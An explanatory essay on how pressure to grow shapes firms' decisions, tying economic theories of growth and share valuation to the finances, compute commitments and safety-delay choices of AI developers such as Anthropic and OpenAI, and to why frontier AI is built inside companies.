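# How pressure on firms to grow shapes AI development, deployment and safety investment

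## What is growth pressure, and must firms grow?

Growth pressure is anything that makes a firm worse off if its revenue, user numbers or market share fails to rise, even if the firm could survive without growing. Economists have argued since the nineteenth century over whether firms grow because their owners want them to or because they have no choice. The question matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because firms build most advanced systems. A few firms, the frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose models. Many more, the adopters, use AI in their business without training such models. If growth pressure changes what these firms build, when they release it or how much care they take, it affects people who never bought anything from them.

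### One release date, several motives

Suppose a frontier developer finishes training a model. It can release the model at once, or it can spend two more months paying people to look for ways to misuse it, running it through thousands of trial tasks, and fixing the problems they find. The testing and the delay are a safety investment, meaning money, staff, compute or time that a firm uses to make harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models. The firm could instead use the same people and chips for capability research, which aims to make models more capable.

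One reason to release in March rather than two months later is profit, the revenue left after costs. Waiting means paying testers and receiving sales revenue later. If sales are only delayed, the cost is small. For a company whose investors want a return of 10% a year, receiving every future payment two months later lowers the value of those payments today by about 1.6%. The loss is larger if a successor will replace the model on a fixed date, because a model that would have been on sale for a year loses a sixth of that time.

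Growth is a different reason from profit. A company can grow without profit by giving its product away, or stay profitable for decades by serving the same customers at the same price. Growth affects the March decision when someone is counting on an increase, such as investors who expect revenue to double by December or a lender who made a loan on that assumption.

Racing is a response to rivals' timing. If a rival plans to release in April, the developer may fear losing a first-mover advantage, the lasting gain in customers, data or position that goes to the firm that releases first. How much it should fear this depends on how long the gain would last. The developer loses much more revenue if customers sign up with the rival in April and stay for years than if they switch back in May. A firm with no wish to expand may still race to keep the customers it has, and a monopolist with no one to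 race may be under heavy pressure to grow because of its debts.

None of these calculations include harm to outsiders. Economists call such harm an externality, meaning a cost or benefit of a firm's action that falls on people outside the firm. If a criminal uses the model to defraud pensioners who have never used it, the pensioners bear most of the loss. Even a profitable developer under no pressure to grow might therefore skip the two months of tests, because it would be paying to protect other people, so growth pressure is not necessarily the cause when a developer skips them.

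### Where the pressure comes from

The oldest explanation is competition. Karl Marx, in *Wage Labour and Capital*, described manufacturers who buy better machinery to undersell their rivals. The rivals then buy the same machinery, and the price falls to the new, lower cost of production. Each manufacturer owns an expensive machine but earns very little on each item. The manufacturer has to sell far more than before just to replace the machine when it wears out, so a wider market becomes "a question of life and death". Then somebody buys a still better machine, and the cycle repeats.

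Joseph Schumpeter (1950), in *Creative Destruction*, thought that economists worried too much about cheaper versions of the same product and too little about new products. In his example, a neighbourhood shop has less to fear from another shop like itself than from the department store, the mail-order house and the supermarket. Such competition strikes at firms' "foundations and their very lives", and it "disciplines before it attacks", meaning that even a company with no current competitors behaves as though one were about to enter. This explains well why market leaders keep investing, but it explains less fully why they grow, since a firm could in principle replace its old product with a new one and sell the same amount.

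Marx's expensive machine is an example of a fixed cost, which stays the same however many customers a firm has. Fixed costs put pressure on firms to grow. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on developing its model and $50 a year on serving each customer. Its average cost per customer is $150 with 10 million customers and $75 with 40 million. If a company with 40 million customers charges $100, it earns $25 on each, while a rival with 10 million that matches the price loses $50 on each. In *Fear of stagnation*, a review of theories of why growth might be compulsory, Richters and Siemoneit (2017) observe that this can force companies to get big quickly in winner-takes-all markets. Network effects, where a service becomes more useful as more people join it, also push companies to grow.

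Still, economies of scale only require a firm to reach a certain size, after which it can stop growing. At a price of $100, the company in the example breaks even at 20 million customers. It has to keep growing only if its fixed cost keeps rising. If next year's model costs $2 billion to develop, and the price and cost of service stay the same, the company will need 40 million customers to break even.

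Managers may also like size for its own sake. Shareholders own a large corporation, but salaried managers run it, and the economist William Baumol noticed that managers' pay and the range of activities they control follow the firm's size more directly than its profit. Chirat (2020), in *The correspondence between Baumol and Galbraith (1957–1958)*, used archived letters to show how Baumol arrived at his 1959 model, in which the firm maximises sales revenue so long as profit does not fall below an acceptable minimum. Baumol also thought that falling sales weaken a firm's hold on its market and put off customers, retailers and suppliers of capital.

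A hypothetical example shows how much profit Baumol's managers would give up for more revenue. Suppose a firm can sell Q units at a price of 100 − Q each, and each unit costs 20 to make. Profit is highest at 40 units, with revenue of 2,400 and profit of 1,600. Revenue is highest at 50 units, with revenue of 2,500 and profit of 1,500. If the owners will accept a profit of 1,500, Baumol's managers make 50 units.

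In work from 1963 and 1964, Robin Marris assumed that managers pursue a rate of growth rather than a level of sales. In his model, managers expand the firm's capital as fast as they can, largely with earnings not paid out to shareholders. The threat of a takeover restrains them, because if they spend on poor projects, the share price falls and a buyer can acquire the firm and dismiss them.

John Kenneth Galbraith, who read Baumol's argument in draft in January 1958, complained of a "major contradiction" in it, because Baumol's firms pursued sales when setting prices but profits when deciding what to invest. Baumol conceded that the compromise between the two "varies from firm to firm". Unless someone specifies the minimum profit, the theory therefore fits both a company that sacrifices nearly everything for size and one that sacrifices almost nothing.

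### Share prices that rest on growth

Investors can press for growth even where managers have no taste for it, because they have often paid for it in advance. A share entitles its owner to dividends. Let next year's dividend be D, let dividends grow at a rate g every year for ever, and let investors require a yearly return of r. The price P is then the sum of all future dividends, with a larger discount the longer the wait:

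P = D/(1 + r) + D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + D(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + … = D/(r − g)

The sum is finite only if g is smaller than r. Aswath Damodaran, who teaches valuation at New York University, uses the same formula for any cash flow that grows at a constant rate.

If r is 10%, a company that investors expect never to grow is worth 10 times next year's dividend. If they expect growth of 7%, it is worth 33 times the dividend, and at 8% it is worth 50 times. So if investors lower their forecast from 8% to 7%, the company loses a third of its value, even though next year's dividend is unchanged. Delaying the March release for two months of testing would cost 1.6% of the company's value if investors saw it only as a postponement, but 33% if they took it as a sign that growth would be permanently one percentage point lower.

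The example is exaggerated. Damodaran's own rule is that no company can grow faster than the economy for ever, so 8% in perpetuity is too high for any company. In a more realistic case, dividends grow by 20% a year up to the tenth year and by 4% a year after that. With r still at 10%, the shares are worth about 48 times next year's dividend. If the fast growth turns out to be 19%, they lose about 6% of their value, much less than they would lose from a one-point shortfall in the perpetual case. If it turns out to be 15%, they lose 28%. Investors can only guess at dividends more than ten years away, yet 71% of the original price comes from them.

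Growth is not valuable in itself, because a company usually has to pay for it. In *How much is growth worth*, Damodaran (2012) gives the example of a firm that earns $10 million a year after tax, valued at a 10% discount rate. If the firm never grows and pays out all its earnings, it is worth $10 million / 0.10 = $100 million. If it instead invests 20% of its earnings in new projects that return 15% and pays out the remaining $8 million, it grows at 3% a year and is worth $8 million / (0.10 − 0.03), or about $114 million.

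The gain depends entirely on the 15%. Call the return on new projects R. To grow at a rate g the firm must reinvest a fraction g/R of its earnings E, which makes its value

V = E(1 − g/R)/(r − g)

If R equals r, this reduces to E/r, and growth adds no value at any rate. With R at 10%, Damodaran's firm would have to reinvest 30% of its earnings to grow at 3%, and it would be worth $100 million, the same as without growth. With R at 6%, it would have to reinvest half its earnings, and its value would drop to about $71 million. O'Reilly's *Fundamental Principles of Value Creation*, a chapter from a valuation textbook, gives the same rule, that growth raises a company's value only when the return on invested capital exceeds the cost of that capital. Damodaran (2011), in *Growth part 3 value of growth*, points out one exception. Earnings growth from cutting waste always adds value because it needs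 no new investment, but a firm runs out of waste to cut after a few years.

Shareholders who did this arithmetic would tell a company with poor projects to stop growing and pay the money out to them. The share price therefore puts the most pressure to grow on companies whose investors believe that new projects will earn much more than r. That belief is hard to check when the technology is new.

A lower share price means a company must sell more of itself to raise the same amount of money, though it doesn't reduce the cash the company already has. A firm worth $50 billion can raise $5 billion by selling new investors about 9% of itself; at $33 billion it has to sell 13%. Slow-growing companies may also have trouble attracting and keeping talented managers, according to a later chapter of the textbook from O'Reilly, and other firms are much more likely to buy them. That complicates Marris's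 picture, in which the fear of a takeover holds growth back, because managers can lose the company by growing too slowly as well as by growing badly.

### Grow or die?

The growth imperative is the claim that a firm must grow or fail. It is stronger than the claim that growth is attractive, and it is disputed. The Marxian economist Richard Smith defended it in 2010 under the maxim "grow or die", and Richters and Siemoneit describe the debate that followed. Smith argued that rising productivity makes firms seek new markets for their extra output, that competition makes them fight for market share so they can produce on a larger scale, and that shareholders demand ever higher profits. The ecological economist Philip Lawn replied in 2011 that the gains from a finer division of labour and larger scale eventually run out, and that shareholders can get higher profits from better products or lower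 costs. In his view, a firm needs profit to survive but can make a profit without growing.

Basic accounting supports Lawn's position. A firm with revenue of $100 million and costs of $90 million, including $8 million of depreciation (the yearly wear on its equipment), can spend the $8 million replacing what has worn out, pay the remaining $10 million to its owners, and do the same every year. This is Damodaran's firm without growth. If its assets are worth $100 million, its owners receive 10% a year indefinitely, as much as they could earn elsewhere at similar risk. In the textbook model of perfect competition, every firm is in this position and none has to expand.

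Myron Gordon and Jeffrey Rosenthal argued in 2003 that bad luck alone would eventually bankrupt a firm that doesn't grow. In their model, profits vary at random around an average that covers costs and whatever the owners take out, and a firm goes bankrupt when its equity, the owners' stake, falls to zero. If a firm retains no profit, its equity has no upward trend, and a run of bad years eventually wipes it out. A growing firm builds up a reserve. Richters and Siemoneit reject the model because its owners take out the same share in bad years as in good ones, which real owners need not do, and because its results depend on very large swings in profit. Their objection holds for a firm that can cut its payouts, but it is weaker for one that owes fixed amounts to lenders and landlords every year. Even that firm can protect itself by saving cash, which it can do without increasing its sales.

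Richters and Siemoneit define a growth imperative for a firm as outside conditions that make it increase its economic efforts to avoid existential consequences, chiefly being unable to cover its costs. A mechanism that adds pressure without threatening the firm's existence is only a growth driver. The opening definition of growth pressure includes both. By Richters and Siemoneit's definitions, managers' desire for larger firms is a driver, and so is the share price for a firm that covers its costs. Competition between firms with the same technology is not an imperative either.

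One mechanism does meet the definition, and it is close to Schumpeter's. When rivals adopt techniques that cut costs or improve the product, a firm that only replaces its old equipment loses customers until it cannot pay its bills. It has to invest more than it would take to replace what wears out, and at that point Lawn's "profit or die" becomes Smith's "grow or die". Some firms, usually in niches, escape this pressure. Richters and Siemoneit (2019), in *Growth imperatives*, describe the result as a feedback loop in which each gain in efficiency forces the next. Siemoneit's 2023 thesis, *Growth imperatives as a conflict between efficiency and justice*, again found the other proposed mechanisms for firms implausible under the definition.

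This is the best case for a growth imperative, but its conclusion goes further than its evidence. Richters and Siemoneit cite evidence on cheap energy and the replacement of labour by machines across whole economies, not on whether individual firms that stayed the same size failed more often than those that grew. A firm can also need to invest without needing to sell more. If the new equipment costs no more than the old, the firm can pay for it from the money it sets aside for depreciation.

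It also matters what is supposed to grow. *Defining growth dependence* (Janischewski, Bohnenberger, Kranke and colleagues, 2026) asks anyone who calls a system dependent on growth to state what the system is, what they count as growth, how they measure it, and which useful function would suffer without it. A company whose next model costs twice as much may need more revenue, for example, but it could get that by raising prices without adding users. The paper's definition also covers systems that could survive without growth but could no longer perform some function adequately, a case that the word "imperative" misses. A developer might survive without growing, yet be unable to pay for the testing it used to do.

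Whether a particular firm needs to grow depends largely on whether it is profitable. Lawn's reply assumes that there is a profit to pay out. A company that spends more than it earns cannot sustain its present size on its own. It has to grow until its revenue covers its costs, cut those costs, or find investors to cover the difference, and investors usually cover it because they expect growth. For such a company, the share-price arithmetic affects survival, because a lower forecast can end the funding. Companies in this position may be common. Schumpeter estimated that in the prosperous 1920s about half of American corporations ran at a loss, at zero profit, or at profits too small to have justified the effort, and he thought that the few enormous successes attracted capital to the rest.

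A profitable firm must also grow if each generation of its product costs the firm more than the last and customers leave firms that fall behind, because it then needs new revenue each time to stay in the market. Debts, leases and supply contracts sized for a bigger business than the firm now has also force it to grow. A firm with steady profits, little debt, loyal customers and a slow-moving technology can choose not to grow, and the worst it will suffer is a lower share price and perhaps a takeover.

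Which of these descriptions fits a frontier developer depends on its finances, and its own decisions can change which one applies. A developer whose revenue comfortably pays for the data centres it uses today can stay the size it is. If it signs a ten-year lease on three times as much compute, it needs enough new customers to use that compute. Spending two months on testing, which it could easily have managed before, may now cause it to miss a payment.

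## How strong is the pressure on AI developers?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has signed compute contracts sized for a much bigger business than it has now. Outsiders have been able to put numbers on those contracts since 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed a Form S-1, the registration statement a company must file before it can sell shares to the American public. The form sets out the company's accounts and the risks it faces. Anthropic amended it several times and began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. It sold its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The sale raised more than $81.3 billion, the most any company has initially raised in a stock market listing, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). OpenAI, its main rival, is still private, so most of what outsiders know about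 its finances comes from leaks.

### Anthropic's revenue and its bills

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the second quarter and about twelve times as much as a year earlier, but it made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. In the first amendment to the filing, the company attributed the loss to $5.0 billion of spending on compute under short-term contracts and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

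The $5.0 billion helps explain why developers sign long contracts. Anthropic pays much more for compute at short notice than under its multi-year agreements, so if it expects to grow, it saves money by committing to buy years ahead. Once it has committed, it needs the growth it expected to pay for that compute.

By 10 November, Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments, most of them for compute, came to $900.9 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026 and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. If revenue stayed at the last quarter's level, Anthropic would bring in $67.8 billion over a year, which is less than the first year's commitments alone, and it would still have to pay its employees.

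The timetable makes it possible to work out how fast revenue has to rise. There are 17 quarters between September 2026 and the end of 2030. If revenue grows by a fraction q every quarter, the total in billions of dollars is

16.96 × [(1 + q) + (1 + q)² + … + (1 + q)¹⁷]

This reaches 451.6 when q is about 4.8%, or 21% a year. At that rate the commitments would take all of Anthropic's revenue and leave nothing for salaries. A more realistic target keeps compute at its recent share of revenue. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers and $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Together that was 74% of its $16.3 billion revenue. For the commitments to stay at 74% of revenue until 2030, revenue would have to grow by about 35% a year and reach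 roughly $240 billion a year by the end of that period. That is much slower than Anthropic's recent growth of 47% in three months, but very few companies of this size have ever grown by 35% a year for four years.

Anthropic has committed to spend much more than its customers have committed to pay it. About 80% of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue still to earn. The company told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, and that it expects its growth rate to fall. So far the customers have stayed, and Rijo reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that the customers of a year ago now spend about nine times as much.

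Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that if the company reserves too little compute, its customers go to competitors, and if it reserves too much, it may not earn enough to pay for it. He said Anthropic plans around a forecast near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten.

Not all of the $900.9 billion in commitments is firm. Of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic had reported a week earlier, $213.8 billion was subject to conditions or rights of termination, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The firmest part is the $276.2 billion promised to three cloud companies. Google is due the most, about $121 billion, while Amazon is due $110 billion and Microsoft about $45 billion. Sean (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic owes these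 sums whether or not it uses the computing capacity, but pays only as the suppliers deliver it, so a late data centre would delay payment.

Anthropic also has a lot of cash. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), it had raised $141 billion from investors before the listing and still had $131 billion of it. The listing brings the total to roughly $210 billion, excluding a small part that went to existing shareholders who sold.

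If Anthropic signed no new contracts and its revenue stopped growing, it would take in $288 billion over the 17 quarters and owe $452 billion. Its savings would cover the gap of about $163 billion and leave about $47 billion for everything else. Costs other than compute ran at about $10 billion a year in the first half of 2026, so the $47 billion would just about last until the end of 2030. After that, the remaining commitments average $30 billion a year, less than half of present revenue.

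By this rough estimate, Anthropic needs growth to cover its costs from revenue, but it could survive without growth by spending its savings. The estimate's weak point is the assumption that revenue holds steady. Customers who can leave without notice may do so if rivals' models improve and Claude doesn't, and a price war would cut revenue even if they all stayed.

Shareholders paid almost entirely for growth that hasn't happened yet, so the share price leaves far less room for slow growth. If investors want 10% a year and expect no growth, a company worth $1.5 trillion has to make $150 billion a year in profit, more than twice Anthropic's current revenue. By 4 December the shares stood 45% above the offer price, which raises the required profit to about $217 billion.

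### OpenAI's larger losses

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is closer to needing growth to survive. *OpenAI内部大会释放失落信号* (史, 2026), a Chinese news report on a staff meeting, gives its revenue as $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6.7 billion in the second. Revenue then grew by 50% in the third quarter and stalled. At the end of November, annualised revenue was about $50 billion, the same as two months before and about 20% below the company's target. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, relays these figures from anonymous sources in the *Wall Street Journal*, who partly blamed the stall on the poor reception of the company's latest model.

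Annualised revenue is a full-year figure extrapolated from a shorter period. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its figure, so a comparison with Anthropic's $67.8 billion is only rough. The difference in losses is too big for accounting methods to explain. OpenAI's operating loss in its latest quarter was $13.5 billion, more than Anthropic has lost in its history (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*).

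OpenAI has about $130 billion of cash and expects to use up $45 billion of it in 2026. At that rate, the money would last just under three years. The company could make it last longer by spending less on research and compute, at the risk of falling further behind the rivals that are already taking its customers. Otherwise, it needs more revenue or more investors.

Investors have become harder to persuade since they gave OpenAI $122 billion in March. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) reports that by early December the company had raised only about $11 billion of the $20 billion it sought, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and had postponed its IPO until 2027. Forlini suggests slow growth as one possible reason, though two flat months are a short record. OpenAI replied that its annualised revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter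 and that its advertising sales were growing fast.

### Developers with other income

Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising. xAI is part of SpaceX, which launches rockets, sells satellite internet access and raised $85.7 billion when it listed in June. If AI revenue at any of these companies stayed flat for several years, the rest of the business could go on paying for research and data centres. They still want growth from AI, perhaps badly, because their shareholders expect it and because a better AI product could draw people away from search engines and social networks. That is the kind of competition Schumpeter described, and it threatens profits these companies already have.

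Google and SpaceX also make money when a rival grows, since both sell compute to Anthropic. A supplier that has built data centres for a developer depends on that developer's growth.

That dependence showed in share prices on 4 December, after the report of OpenAI's flat revenue. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out data centres for AI, fell by 12%. Shares in Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, fell by 8%, though its chief executive's appearance before a Senate committee the day before had also unsettled investors. trend's *OpenAI verfehlt interne Umsatzziele deutlich* (2026) reported that shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's investors, dropped sharply in Japan. A developer that misses its targets can therefore expect complaints from suppliers as well as from its own shareholders.

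### Do investors force developers to maximise profit?

Some critics of AI companies draw a stronger conclusion from sums like these. They argue that only companies that maximise profit can stay at the frontier, whatever the founders intended. The argument has four steps:

1. Frontier models cost so much that only large technology companies and very large investors can pay for them.
2. These backers expect returns to match, and they won't pay for a model that the developer might hold back for the sake of people outside the company.
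3. If a developer disappoints them, they can take their money and compute to a less scrupulous one, and the staff will follow.
4. A developer that puts anything ahead of profit therefore loses its funding and drops out.

The Financial Times' *AI companies are just companies* also concludes that when companies' internal principles conflict with profit, "profit will win every time", within the limits of the law. It sees no problem with this, on the grounds that profit and the common good usually coincide. Amodei partly agrees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts safety because its rivals do, but he also thinks a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially.

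The accounts support the claim about cost, showing that Anthropic spent about 60% of its first-half revenue on compute and infrastructure for research before anyone could know how well the resulting models would sell.

It is harder to show that investors refuse to fund caution. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to work on safety and security. Its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). If investors require a 10% annual return, delaying every future payment to them by six weeks should by itself have lowered the share price by about 1%. The drop should have been much larger if they had taken the delay as a sign of permanently slower growth.

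This is one morning's price, and it has other possible explanations. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to break encryption, which some investors may have taken as a sign of its models' capability. The delay also applied to a model that didn't exist yet, so Anthropic gave up no current sales. Still, if investors always punished delay, we would expect the price to have fallen.

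OpenAI's experience fits the critics' argument better, because its investors hesitated just as its growth was stalling. Perhaps investors tolerate delay from a company whose sales rise by 47% in a quarter but not from one whose sales are flat. The comparison can't establish this, because the two companies differ in too many other ways, especially in their losses.

Investors' threat to take their money elsewhere is strong before they invest and much weaker afterwards. People who bought Anthropic's shares can't ask for their $83 back and can only sell to someone else. They also can't vote the managers out, because the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The takeover threat in Marris's theory, which was supposed to discipline managers who neglect profit, hardly applies to such a company.

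Employees can also put pressure on a developer. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft offered to hire him and any employees who wanted to follow. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned as chief executive within days. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI and supplied its compute, but had no seat on its board.

Earning enough to keep going can be very different from earning as much as possible, but the last step of the argument treats them as the same. Suppose Anthropic is on the path where revenue grows by 21% a year and just covers its commitments, and growth stops for three months before resuming at the same rate. By the end of 2030 the company would have taken in about $21 billion less, around a tenth of its savings. A developer in that position can afford a few such pauses for safety. OpenAI can afford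 fewer because it is already spending its savings, and Google could probably afford more than either.

Investors limit how much profit a developer can give up, and that limit differs a good deal between companies and changes over time. Anthropic can give up a lot of profit now because it used little of its investors' money while it grew, but every long contract it signs reduces the amount it can give up.

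Competitors may put more pressure on AI developers than investors do. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its competitors unless it succeeds in using its AI to build better AI. If that is right, patient shareholders and $210 billion in the bank would let the company wait, but its customers could still leave in the meantime.

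## Why is the most capable AI built inside companies?

Universities and government laboratories used to train many of the most capable AI models, but they now train very few. If they trained the most capable models today, growth pressure would have far less influence on the technology, because a university has no share price to protect and a government laboratory has no customers to lose to a rival.

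### Who builds AI now

Companies built 87 of the 95 notable AI models released in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Companies and universities built five together, universities built one without a company, and other organisations built two. OpenAI built 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. The research group Epoch AI compiles the list of notable models by hand, picking those that advance the state of the art, attract many citations or have historical importance. Advancing the state of the art takes a lot of compute, so companies' share of all AI models, including small and specialised ones, is probably lower. Universities still produced 68% of AI papers in 2024, while companies produced 11%.

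Companies also own most of the computing power used for AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that their share of the computing power in AI supercomputers rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in early 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. The dataset covers only 10–20% of such machines, and because companies disclose less about theirs than governments do, the real shift may be larger. By the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

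The movement of researchers is less one-sided. In 2004, 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities took jobs in companies. That share reached 77% in 2022 and then fell to 65% in 2024, which Stanford HAI considers evidence against a "brain drain" from universities. The share fell because universities hired more new PhDs, going from 79 in 2022 to 145 in 2024, while company hiring barely changed, from 280 to 288. These figures leave out established professors who move to companies.

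### How growth pays for training

In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet on two graphics cards designed for video games. It recognised objects in photographs much better than any earlier program. The next year Google bought their start-up for about $44 million. So companies were already competing for AI researchers when a university could still easily afford to train a leading model.

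In 2019, the leading AI supercomputer had hardware worth about $200 million. By March 2025, the leader was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, with hardware worth an estimated $7 billion, or 35 times as much. Training is a fixed cost that a developer has to pay before anyone uses the model.

A company can raise this money by selling shares in its future profits. The faster investors expect it to grow, the smaller the stake it has to sell. A university with the same researchers and plans has no shares to sell. It can apply for a grant, but the funding agency earns no return that it could put toward a larger one.

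Once the model exists, each additional customer costs the developer little. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 cents of every dollar of revenue on serving its customers. That is more than most software costs to run, but it leaves a lot of money for the next model. Customers also supply information that a laboratory without a product doesn't have, such as which answers people reject and which tasks the model fails to finish. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and about half for serving users.

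*Trends in AI Supercomputers* describes the result as a reinforcing cycle in which investment pays for better machines, the machines produce more capable models, and the models attract more users and investment. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) gives much the same account and calls it a cumulative advantage.

Revenue from AI models can't have started this cycle, though. Companies already built 96% of the largest models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010, and the first mass-market chatbot of this kind, ChatGPT, came out only in November 2022. Google and Meta funded their early models from advertising profits. OpenAI had no such profits and had to change its legal form to raise the money.

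### OpenAI's change of form in 2019

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, which its founders said would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its backers pledged $1 billion, but donations came to only about $130 million. In March 2019 the nonprofit set up OpenAI LP, a company that could take money from investors, saying it wanted "to rapidly increase our investments in compute and talent". The nonprofit's board kept control of the company.

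The new company put a limit on investors' profits. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Somebody who invested $10 million could therefore earn up to $1 billion. Such a high limit did little to weaken investors' interest in growth, because the company would have to become enormously valuable before it applied. (OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured again in 2025.)

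Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its supplier of compute. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model much larger than its predecessors, on Microsoft's machines and began selling access to it in 2020. OpenAI's compute has since grown at a rate that donations could hardly have paid for. According to Epoch AI, the electrical power of the data centres OpenAI uses roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, and the company has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, nearly 400 times all the donations the nonprofit received.

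### Would cost alone have moved AI into companies?

OpenAI's history also fits a simpler explanation, that frontier AI became too expensive for anyone except large companies and the prospect of growth had little to do with it. Cost does explain why universities fell behind. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs, the chips that train most AI models, at a time. If 200 such researchers pooled their GPUs, they would have about 800. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's research and training alone used roughly a thousand times as much compute as those 800 chips would provide.

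But high costs don't usually move research into companies. The James Webb Space Telescope cost about $10 billion, more than the hardware in Colossus, and governments paid for it because nobody expected it to make money.

Governments also had the computers needed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* lists a government machine as the world's most powerful AI supercomputer until at least the middle of 2023. It was first Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, then China's Sunway OceanLight, and then Oak Ridge's Frontier. Summit had 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the same type of chip, and the supercomputer Microsoft announced for OpenAI in 2020 had 10,000 GPUs. The US government could have trained a model like GPT-3 on hardware it already owned, but it had built Summit for scientists in many fields to share. The paper's dataset covers government machines better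 than company ones, so it may be missing some large company machines from those years, but that doesn't affect the comparison with OpenAI.

Governments fell behind companies only later. The computing power of companies' leading machines grew 2.7 times a year between 2019 and early 2025, compared with 1.9 times for government and university machines. The US government's Frontier supercomputer and its successor, El Capitan, cost about $600 million each. The government could have afforded a $7 billion machine, but it had no product to earn the money back and no rival about to take its customers.

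Programmes that give researchers public compute are much smaller and serve a different purpose. The pilot of America's National AI Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million, about 0.5% of the cost of Colossus's hardware, for a centre to run a permanent version. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) judged that widening access to compute would help many researchers but was unlikely to narrow the gap much. Since these programmes divide a small amount of compute among many people, they can't show whether a government could reach the frontier by concentrating its money on one model.

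Nonprofits have built more capable models than their budgets would suggest. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research laboratory in Seattle, released Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. According to Stanford HAI, the model did about as well on several tests as xAI's Grok 4, which is nearly 90 times larger. The institute achieved this mainly by selecting its training data carefully. But it produced only one of the notable models of 2025, and matching an existing model on several tests is easier than being the first to reach that level.

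Chinese developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest case to explain by pressure to grow. DeepSeek gives its models away, and in its early years its money came from the profits of its founder's hedge fund rather than from outside investors who expected growth. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. Even if that figure is right, *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025) points out that the whole effort needed more money than most researchers have. So a company with a rich owner can get close to the frontier without promising investors growth.

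Other Chinese developers look more like American ones. Alibaba rents out compute, and a free model can bring it customers. Z.ai and MiniMax went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 while still losing money, so their shareholders were paying for future growth.

Cost explains why universities stopped building the most capable AI, but not why companies took their place instead of governments. The prospect of sales better explains that, along with governments' decision not to compete. A government that wanted its own frontier model badly enough could still pay for one without expecting to sell anything. In *Artificial Intelligence and work*, Deranty and Corbin (2022) name profit and national rivalry as the two main pressures on AI, and point out that the American military has driven much of the country's AI development since the 1980s.

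### Suppliers and contractors

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Some of these suppliers also own part of their customers. In November 2025, for example, Microsoft said it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of compute from Microsoft.

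Investing in a customer can cost a supplier less than it seems. Suppose a cloud company invests $5 billion in a developer, which spends all of it on the cloud company's compute. If that compute costs $3 billion to provide, the cloud company has paid $3 billion for shares worth $5 billion. It also reports $5 billion in sales. The value of its shares and its future sales to the developer then both depend on the developer's growth.

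Frontier developers account for only part of the demand for data centres. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest US developers used compute equivalent to about 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, a little over a third of Stanford HAI's worldwide figure of 17.1 million. Companies use much of the rest to choose advertisements and posts for social networks or to serve other cloud customers.

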